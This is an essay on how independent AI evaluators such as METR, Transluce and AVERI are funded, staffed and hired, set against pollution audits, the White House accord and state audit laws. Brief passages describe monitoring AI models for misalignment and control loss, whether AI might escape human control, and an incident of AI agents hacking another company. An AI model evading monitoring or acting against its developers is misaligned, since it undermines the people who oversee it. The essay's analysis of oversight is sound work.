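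Some clues come from outside the randomised comparison. When the bonuses began, the pollution that auditors reported at new-rules plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. Auditors who had recently had a surprise check at an old-rules plant also became more accurate at such plants. But other things could have changed at the same times.

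The parts probably depend on one another. An auditor with higher pay and no spot checks could keep the extra money and still invent numbers. An auditor that faced spot checks but still needed clients would have a reason to be lenient whenever it thought it wouldn't be caught. Assigning auditors by lottery would still produce bad audits if the fees were too low to cover the work.

Pollution is also easier to check than most things auditors examine. A second team can repeat a reading ten days later with the same equipment, whereas two competent accountants can honestly disagree about what a company's loans are worth. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as in company accounts. The proposed federal clearinghouse for AI audits should also use longer assignments if it assigns auditors to companies. Longer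 assignments give auditors and clients more time to become friendly, although the client still couldn't end the assignment early.

### From experiment to law

The researchers funded the central pool in Gujarat with money they had raised for the study from donors and public research agencies. That money paid for two years of honest auditing, and the results led a government to require it. Funding a trial like this costs much less than building a profession. The researchers estimated the total cost of the new system, including equipment to reduce pollution, at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

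According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the study, the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and checks by academic auditors in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. 3ie doesn't list the accuracy bonus, the one part with separate evidence in its favour. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that software now picks the auditor, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. Plants pay again, but at a fixed price. J-PAL, a research network to which all four researchers belong, gives no later figures on audit accuracy. Accuracy could have fallen since, for example if the checkers became friendly with the auditors, a risk the researchers raised.

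India extended random assignment of auditors to the whole country in August 2025, through rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025). The rules bar auditors from checking their own earlier work or taking gifts from the plants, and let the government deregister auditors who falsify data. But an auditor's listed tasks also include audits that a company assigns directly, which fits poorly with random assignment. The rules leave the size of the audit fee and how auditors receive it to later guidelines.

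## Who pays for and staffs today's AI evaluators

METR, the best-known outside evaluator of frontier AI, takes no payment from the companies it examines. Donors fund it, along with Transluce and AVERI, two newer non-profits. Companies can't punish METR for its findings by withholding fees, so it avoids the conflict of interest that spoiled pollution audits in Gujarat. But donors can leave, as Hewlett did, and many of the people now rich enough to replace them made their money at AI companies.

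### How METR, Transluce and AVERI raise money

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), based in Berkeley, California, studies what AI agents can do on a computer and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It began as a project at the Alignment Research Center and became a separate non-profit in December 2023. Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, started the same year.

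METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding scheme housed at TED, the conference organiser. METR now lists many donors, including the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the Pew Charitable Trusts, which also took part in the early meetings on forest certification. The British government's AI Security Institute also funds METR, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

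METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* says it also cannot take donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The rule on employee donations was apparently looser once. A footnote in an older fundraising post by METR's founder, Beth Barnes, caps one kind of money at less than half of the total and excludes senior decision-makers. This was probably a rule about gifts from company staff.

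METR accepts free tokens, the units in which companies measure and bill the use of their models, and calls the amount significant. Any evaluator has to use a model to test it, but METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, so it would lose something valuable if a company cut them off.

Transluce, which builds software for examining AI agents and also investigates incidents, has looser funding rules. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* permits donations and fees from AI developers, as long as Transluce discloses them and no funder controls what Transluce publishes. In 2025, unrestricted gifts from OpenAI employees made up 6% of Transluce's revenue, and unrestricted gifts from Anthropic employees made up another 32%. The companies themselves gave nothing, and as of November 2026 Transluce had not carried out any paid evaluations.

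More than 38% of Transluce's money could come from wealth made in AI, because the policy counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. The figure would exclude someone who left Anthropic in June with valuable shares and donated in July, as well as an outside investor. Still, anyone who reads a Transluce report on an Anthropic model can find the figure and take it into account.

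Transluce also bars staff from evaluating a developer's systems if they have a significant financial interest in that developer, directly or through a spouse. This rule covers conflicts of interest from an individual's shares, but not from donations to the whole organisation. A researcher with no Anthropic shares would still get about a third of her salary, on average, from donations by Anthropic's employees.

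AVERI, which Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, promotes auditing and works on standards for it, but doesn't intend to audit anyone. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to pay for 14 staff and two years of work. At that rate, $7.5 million would last about 14 months.

AVERI's donors include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the AI Underwriting Company, and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator who also gives to METR. The AI Underwriting Company is a specialised insurer, and its gift somewhat resembles the fire insurers' support for William Merrill's laboratory in 1894. But it also writes standards that auditors would check, so it stands to gain business if auditing spreads. AVERI has also accepted money from current and former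 employees of frontier AI companies, excluding executives. Brundage describes them as "people who know where the bodies are buried" and says they want more accountability.

### Old foundations and new AI fortunes

Coefficient Giving could pay for several organisations of AVERI's size. It gave Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures trends in AI, $22.7 million in October 2026 and about $3.3 million earlier that year, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. The October grant alone was well above AVERI's two-year goal. Grants this large can build an organisation quickly, but they also create the kind of dependence on a funder that hurt conflict resolution when Hewlett left.

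Foundations with no obvious link to AI companies have started to give as well. Ten of them launched Humanity AI, a $500 million programme, in October 2025. They include Ford, MacArthur and Doris Duke, all of which helped to build forest certification. Their money would be easier for outsiders to trust, but it comes to $100 million a year for a very broad programme that also supports artists, journalists and community organisations. Partnership on AI (2026), a forum where companies, academics and campaigners discuss AI, announced that it had received $500,000 in the first round of grants. Unless the foundations make auditing a priority, evaluators will get a small part of the total.

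The new fortunes at AI companies are much larger. In November 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also mentions a recent contribution of 5% in stock to a public benefit fund. Five percent of every $100 billion in company value is $5 billion, ten times Humanity AI's five-year budget. Even a small share of this money would far exceed what evaluators have now.

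Evaluators therefore face an awkward choice, because the donors most able and willing to fund them are often those who appear to have the worst conflicts of interest. If a donor holds $50 million of shares in a company and an evaluator's damning report lowers the share price by 10%, the donor loses $5 million. He may never complain, and may even have given because he wanted tough reports, but the evaluator's director will know about those shares when she plans next year's budget.

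A stock market listing could reduce this problem. Employees who can sell their shares could invest the proceeds elsewhere before they donate, so a bad report on the company would cost them nothing. Evaluators could require donors to do this, or ask them to commit ten years of funding at once through a foundation that neither the donor nor the company controls. Disclosing percentages, as Transluce does, is a reasonable start, but it doesn't reduce the conflict of interest.

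### Recruits, and the companies that want them too

Evaluators mostly recruit from the same small group of people as the companies they examine and the foundations that fund them. Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, also came from OpenAI, and Ajeya Cotra made grants at Open Philanthropy before joining METR. This is hard to avoid in a young field, since few people outside the companies have worked on the most advanced models. Financial auditors also move between audit firms and clients, but those firms have many more people to recruit from.

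Fellowships bring newcomers into the field. MATS, a programme that pairs them with established AI safety researchers, offers fellows the chance to work on auditing with Brundage and Patricia Paskov, AVERI's director of standards. MATS's *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)* lists possible projects such as writing conflict-of-interest standards and designing an AI version of the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of American companies. The mentors spend an hour or two a week with each fellow. They would like some applicants to come from financial auditing, clinical trials or aviation, which is sensible because AI researchers have little experience of running a profession.

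Keeping staff is harder. elizabethbarnes wrote that METR wants people who understand the newest safety research and "might otherwise work at frontier AI labs", so it has to compete directly with the labs for them. Kahn reports that people with both the technical and governance skills for auditing often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit.

Some AI evaluators must be giving up more than half of what they could earn. AVERI's $13 million budget goal works out at about $464,000 per person per year, which has to cover salaries and all other expenses, including rent and travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that stock awards at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee, on top of salary. By comparison, geriatricians earn 9% less than general internists, and that is enough to make recruiting them difficult.

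So far, some evaluators have accepted lower pay out of conviction. Many think AI could be catastrophic and would rather not work for a company that builds it. Palliative care also attracted doctors despite modest pay, at least until its recent recruiting trouble. But continuous audits at several companies would require many more people, most of whom would probably want a normal career with good pay. Job offers from AI companies also affect evaluators who stay, since someone who may want a job at Anthropic in two years has a reason to soften their criticism of it now. Donors could pay for higher salaries, or for contracts that reward evaluators who agree to wait a year or two before joining a company they have examined.

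### A standard and a public letter

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. As a result, evaluators had to say what terms they would need.

Transluce's *Governance* explains that Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. On 4 December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist of minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. It requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and Transluce wrote its rules on money to meet this requirement. METR and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, were also early users of the standard.

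As with the first forest standards, people who wanted to do the inspecting helped write AEF-1. But unlike the Forest Stewardship Council, the forum doesn't rely on a separate body to check whether evaluators comply. Evaluators can follow all, part or none of the checklist, and companies can hire whichever evaluator they prefer.

On 18 September the forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, a number that has since passed 200. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions, which go well beyond an ordinary testing contract:

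- Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
- A company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and findings. Companies may remove material only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
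- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that would survive such conclusions.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

The fourth condition is the hardest for a company to satisfy by itself. It can promise not to sue, but an evaluator that depends on the company's fees will still fear losing them. Donors currently solve this part of the problem. A central pool like the one in Gujarat could do the same if companies had to pay into it and could not choose who got the money.

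Some of the signatories run or work for organisations that companies might bring in as evaluators, including Transluce, METR and SecureBio, so they had an interest in the outcome. But people without that interest also signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many predictions of an AI catastrophe. The letter's support from people with such different views of the danger is a modest sign of legitimacy.

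METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee what evaluators had observed after a series of incidents with AI agents (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Bioethicists also gained much of their authority from senators who wanted independent advice, but Congress later gave them a formal role, which METR doesn't have.

### The charge that independence is manufactured

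In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) disputes that the forum's members are independent. He traced the links between AI companies, charities and the forum's twelve member organisations. In the pattern he describes, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities create evaluators, and staff move between all of them. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has put a lot of money into AI safety.

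Bak-Coleman gives the examples of Page Hedley and Rajiv Dattani. Hedley runs Guidelight, a forum member, and has worked for OpenAI, Longview Philanthropy and two research groups with effective altruist funding. Dattani is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR and was a founding adviser to Transluce. He also co-founded the AI Underwriting Company, AVERI's donor, so he connects three evaluation groups and an insurer that wants their field to grow.

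Some of the philanthropic money in this field also comes from investors in AI companies. METR's donors include people advised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the fortune of Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first large investment round. Coefficient Giving relies mostly on Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and another early Anthropic investor. METR doesn't list Coefficient as a donor, but its published rule against gifts from company employees doesn't cover investors.

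Bak-Coleman judges these arrangements by a test from METR's policy. He asks whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust" in an assessment after reading a full account of its staff's conflicts of interest. He then asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were a charity called Cleaner Futures. He expects defenders to reply that some investors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles or that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that the overall structure would still damage trust.

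SE Gyges (2026) makes a related argument in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* but focuses more on personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks METR is too small for the job and has no power that Anthropic couldn't take away.

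Bak-Coleman's evidence shows that evaluators have close links with companies and investors, but not that the links have changed any finding. The oil comparison is also less damaging than it sounds, because oil companies funded research to make their products look safe, while many donors to AI evaluators worry that AI is more dangerous than its makers admit. If those donors influence evaluators, they may well push them towards alarm. That would also be a bias, and it would not cancel out a reluctance to offend friends at Anthropic. An evaluator could exaggerate the danger of AI in general and still be too lenient about one company's safeguards.

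His point about appearances is stronger. When an evaluator's donors, landlord and friends all have links to the company, disclosure shows a suspicious reader those links but can't make the reader trust the evaluator. The best available answer is to look at what the evaluators have done when they had something unwelcome to report.

### What METR wrote about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 are a good test of its independence, because Gyges thinks METR is too close to Anthropic. In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on automated AI research and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to provide much evidence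 about the risk.

In October, three METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's August argument that its models were unlikely to do serious harm by pursuing aims of their own. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

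Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's written report for the October review, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR made small edits in response to the company's comments but changed none of its conclusions. This outcome is some evidence of Anthropic's restraint as well as METR's independence, but no evaluator should have to rely on a company's restraint.

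The November assessment went deeper. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data as it prepared its share sale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. That is roughly half a year of one person's time, which somewhat supports Gyges's complaint about size.

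METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. This finding was awkward for Amodei, who had just called for the industry to slow down. But such fast improvement may have pleased investors who were about to buy Anthropic's shares, so publishing the estimate is weaker evidence of independence than the October criticism.

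A second November review is more revealing. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and admitted that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public version was more reassuring than the company's own analysis justified, and only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed this out.

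METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by July, though the risk of catastrophe was still low. Cotra (2026) went further the next day in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the confidential evidence, but she wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the line in its own safety policy, which is AI doubling the earlier rate of progress. An organisation afraid of offending Anthropic would probably have discouraged her from publishing this.

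On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing that it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR may have hastened the admission but was not the only cause, because Anthropic had already told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR published three rounds of criticism within six months, whereas American accounting firms reviewing one another gave no major firm an adverse report in 25 years. This is strong evidence against the idea that METR's independence is only for show. A sceptic could reply that METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but accepted, in October and November, that the risk was low. A friendly critic would do that, but so would an honest one if the risk really was low. The harder test will come when METR thinks a model is too dangerous to use and Anthropic disagrees.

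### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Readers have to take much of METR's November assessment on trust. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and say where they depended on missing evidence, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

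Keeping evidence private can be reasonable, since company auditors also rely on confidential material. But a company auditor's conclusion is easier to trust because the auditor follows published standards and government-backed inspectors can examine its files afterwards, whereas nobody has the authority to examine METR's.

Published standards would also be hard to write now. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it, since researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. They can't develop one if each evaluator's reasoning depends on evidence that others never see. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, but the redactions also protect the company from its competitors, and only Anthropic and METR can judge how much of the missing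 material had to stay secret.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. METR had taken on the October review, which came out five days later, under older terms. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, says the team has six people and Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. Judged against the forum's letter, METR's position at Anthropic is good in some respects and weak in others.

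| What the letter asks for | METR at Anthropic in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Independence | No fees, and no gifts from employees; free tokens and close social ties |
| Several evaluators | SecureBio and Accenture also engaged |
| Openness, with limited redaction | METR disclosed the redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |
| Protection from retaliation | Donors pay METR, but Anthropic can still end its access |
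| Access like a senior employee's | Written report only for the October review, under older terms; much wider access under the terms announced on 15 October |

A second evaluator with equal access could check METR's reading of the secret evidence and say publicly whether it agreed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as its other evaluators. SecureBio's speciality is biology, so it isn't an obvious choice to check estimates of how fast AI research is progressing. Accenture is large enough to provide the staff that METR lacks, but in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The letter asks companies to avoid evaluators they do other significant business with, because of the kind of conflict of interest Arthur Andersen had when it was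 both Enron's auditor and its consultant.

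## Who will hire or require AI auditors

Six AI companies have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits of the largest developers from 2028. Together these could give frontier AI auditors their first steady clients, but the companies' promise is voluntary and the Illinois audits are more than a year away. Businesses that buy AI products also want outside checks, but that demand mostly suits accounting and security firms, which already sell similar services to the same customers.

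### What the six companies promised

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 after meeting President Donald Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan. Each company should adopt internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should have enough authority to act on the risks it finds, outsiders should assess the controls, and an independent board committee should review the results.

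The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. Its chairman, director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he should know the problems of company auditing well. Each company agreed to set up its own safety monitoring team and bring in an outside auditor before the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027 they are supposed to have minimum internal standards for their controls, and they will "aim" to have the board committee meet. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

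The auditors will therefore start work a month before the standards are due. An auditor needs criteria, and here each company seems free to write its own. Suppose one company requires staff to investigate a warning about a model within an hour, and another allows a month. Both could pass an audit of whether they follow their own rules. Such an audit would still be useful, since companies do break their own rules, but it wouldn't show whether the rules were any good.

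Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, lists other gaps. The accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favourable report. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance (independent checks that let others rely on a company's claims), so she would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms, but she is right about these gaps. By her account, the accord also lets companies use either auditors or evaluators, so a few weeks of model testing might count.

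A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Companies have little reason to police one another strictly when each expects the same treatment in return, and audit firms' reviews of each other failed for 25 years. Companies still have some reason to keep the promise. One that breaks it will embarrass itself in front of the White House, and the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive their customers, which might include a company that falsely advertised an independent audit.

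Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering turning the accord into binding regulation, but Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is deadlocked. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Self-regulation would be quicker to set up and easier to revise than a statute, but it wouldn't cover Microsoft, Amazon or any other developer that hasn't signed.

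As of early December, none of the six companies seems to have named an auditor hired under the accord. Anthropic already has METR, SecureBio and Accenture examining parts of its work, so it might be able to meet the deadline without hiring anyone new. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. If the accord allows it, the other five companies could adopt the same approach with less demanding evaluators.

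### How much work the accord would create

With only six clients, limited audits would bring in $1.8–3.6 million in total at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, less than AVERI's budget goal of $6.5 million a year. Moderate audits, at $1 million or more each, would bring in at least $6 million. Only deeper, continuous audits would support a profession. If each cost $4 million a year, the total would be $24 million, which might pay for about 50 people at AVERI's budgeted cost per head.

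These totals leave out repeat work on new models and any audits that smaller developers may want. Prices could also be higher, since the companies are rich and few people can do the work. But with so few clients, an auditor depends heavily on each one. A firm with two of the six as clients, paying equal fees, would lose half its frontier AI income if one left.

The accord could create demand for METR's work without reducing its dependence on donors. Under its present rules, METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, so donors would still have to pay its staff if it agreed to act as the external auditor for one of them. Transluce allows itself to take fees from developers, so it could turn the same demand into income, though this would make it somewhat less independent.

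### What the laws require

The legal requirements are firmer than the accord, but only Illinois has made a yearly audit compulsory.

| Rule | When it applies | Main duties | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days | Companies must disclose how they use outside evaluators |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | No compulsory audit |
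| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | Similar to those in California and New York | An independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories only, since 2025 | Assess and reduce the most serious risks from general-purpose models | Outside evaluation of those models, with two exceptions |

California's law can encourage outside evaluation without requiring it. A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and state in its report on a new frontier model how far they were involved. A company that used nobody could comply by saying so. That admission may embarrass a company whose rivals have all used outside evaluators, but it has little effect if none of them has.

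In 2024 California's legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An early version of SB 53 also included audits starting in 2030, but legislators dropped them before the final vote. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits, although lawmakers were still learning what evaluators do.

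Illinois is therefore the best source of lasting demand in the United States. In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. A developer can't easily avoid the law by leaving Illinois, because it would lose all its customers there. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, though, Illinois will repeat the arrangement that Congress left in place for company accounts in 1933, but without the thousands of working accountants Congress could rely on.

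A federal statute could also override the Illinois requirement before the first audit, perhaps without replacing it. Congress has already tried to override state AI laws, so a donor who expects SB 315 to pay for the profession from 2028 is taking a political risk as well as a commercial one.

The European Union's code of practice helps developers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies can refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but must still comply with the Act in some other way. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose the most serious risks. An evaluation is narrower than an audit. Signatories can skip it if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked for qualified evaluators early enough but couldn't appoint any. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when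 they judge the risk.

Because of the second exception, the strength of European demand for evaluators depends partly on how many there are. If only three teams in the world can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and all three are busy, a company can reasonably say that it found nobody. That claim would be much harder to believe with 20 such teams. Donors who train evaluators would therefore strengthen the legal requirement as well as help companies meet it. This is a better argument for funding training early than any from the history of geriatrics, where having more specialists did not change what Medicare paid.

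The federal government is also doing more of its own testing. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order under which the government asks for access to advanced models a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). Government testers might hire private evaluators, which would add demand. But companies might also cite the government's testing to argue that further outside checks are unnecessary.

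### New York City's unused audits

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that a law requiring audits can produce very few of them. The city council passed it in 2021 to stop hiring software from discriminating, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and publish a summary of the results.

The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates what share of each group the software selects, then divides each share by the highest one. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. U.S. employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The city's law requires the employer to publish the ratio but not to reach 0.8 or any other target.

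For *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports. They found reports from 18 employers, less than 5%, and 13 notices telling applicants about the hiring software. The true compliance rate may be much higher, because some employers didn't use hiring software and others may not have been covered by the requirement.

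Nobody outside a company could easily tell which, and Wright and colleagues consider this a basic flaw in the law. The law covers only software that largely replaces a human decision or counts for more than any other factor. An employer can say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several and conclude that it needs no audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) also says the law seems too narrow to have meaningfully changed what employers do. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to interpret the law narrowly, since publishing the result could help a rejected applicant sue.

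Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two in about two years, which isn't surprising, since applicants may not know that software rejected them. When the auditors called the city's helpline about such software, three-quarters of their calls didn't reach the right place.

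Some of these problems wouldn't affect frontier AI. Illinois will be dealing with a few well-known companies that can't plausibly deny building large models, and officials can check whether each has submitted an audit. The audit's scope could still be a serious problem. If the company decides which models, risks and departments the auditor examines, it can comply every year while keeping its worst problem out of the audit. Officials would need to read the reports, question their scope and repeat some of the work, because checking only that the reports had arrived would show full compliance.

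Local Law 144 also shows the risk to donors of counting on legislation. Someone who trained bias auditors in 2021 because New York City was about to require their work would have expected thousands of clients, but a law creates demand only if companies think somebody will notice when they ignore it.

### Insurers and business customers

Private buyers could create demand for AI audits even if no law requires them. Insurers have the best reason to want accurate audits, as did the fire insurers who paid for Underwriters Laboratories. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers, including Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from some policies. An insurer that excludes these claims does not need an AI auditor, but companies that lose their cover may be willing to pay for an audit to get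 it back.

Insurance alone is unlikely to pay for frontier audits soon. In an invented example, a developer pays $400,000 a year for insurance, its insurer offers 25% off for a satisfactory audit, and even a limited audit costs at least $300,000. The discount would save the developer $100,000. The audit would make financial sense only if the premium were above $1.2 million or the insurer refused to cover the developer without one. Premiums for insurance against the disasters that worry METR would be far higher, but the losses could be larger than any insurer could pay.

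Checks on individual products are cheaper and already have buyers. Before a bank sends customer records to a software supplier, it often asks for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines the supplier's controls over areas such as security and privacy. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. In 2026 it announced a joint offering with AIUC, the insurance company that helped fund AVERI, that combines a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC's standard, AIUC-1. Desai calls the offering promising and explains that it adds technical testing of AI agents, repeated every quarter as the risks change.

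Quarterly testing is an improvement on a certificate that stays valid for years, because a supplier may replace the model behind its agent several times in that period. Suppliers also have a commercial reason to get certified. If a certificate costs a supplier $100,000 and wins it one contract worth $500,000 in profit, it will pay, and so will its competitors once customers start to ask for certificates. Forest certification grew in much the same way when British shops began to question their suppliers.

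AIUC's incentives are mixed. It writes the standard and also arranges insurance, so a lenient certificate could cost it money when a certified agent causes harm. This gives it a stronger incentive to be careful than a certifier that loses nothing when it is wrong, but how much stronger depends on who pays the claims. If other insurers bear most of the losses while AIUC earns money from every new certificate, AIUC has more reason to issue many certificates than to vet each one carefully.

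Even if business customers bought thousands of agent certificates, this market would do little directly for frontier auditing, because the buyers need different information from what a frontier audit provides. A bank needs to know whether its customer-service agent could reveal account details or promise refunds it shouldn't, and an AIUC-1 test can help with that. The test provides little evidence about whether the company that built the underlying model could detect an attempt to sabotage its research, which is the sort of question METR examines.

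Lawsuits may eventually do more to increase demand for audits, though not necessarily for thorough or public ones. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which its AI agents hacked another company, Hugging Face, and that Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company that expects to defend its conduct in court has a reason to get evidence that it was careful. But an audit could also produce evidence that it was careless, so its lawyers may prefer a narrow audit with a confidential report.

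### Will accounting and security firms take the work?

Commercial firms have started to compete for AI auditing work. In *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), four Ernst & Young staff advise boards on how to strengthen their oversight of AI. Firms often publish articles like this to find clients. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, which audits technology companies' security, argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly to protect those who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't".

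Sullivan's concern about undercutting is sensible, even though it also suits his firm. An honest audit of a company might take ten people two months. A careless competitor could send two people for two weeks, charge a quarter of the price and produce a report that looks much the same to outsiders. The cheaper firm would win most of the contracts unless clients or officials could tell the difference. Pollution auditors in Gujarat undercut honest auditors in much the same way.

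Accounting and security firms have several advantages over METR and Transluce, including thousands of staff, quality reviews, liability insurance and contracts that company lawyers already understand. They can also take fees without abandoning a founding principle. Many companies would be more comfortable with them, because a SOC 2 report normally goes only to the client and selected customers, while METR publishes its criticisms.

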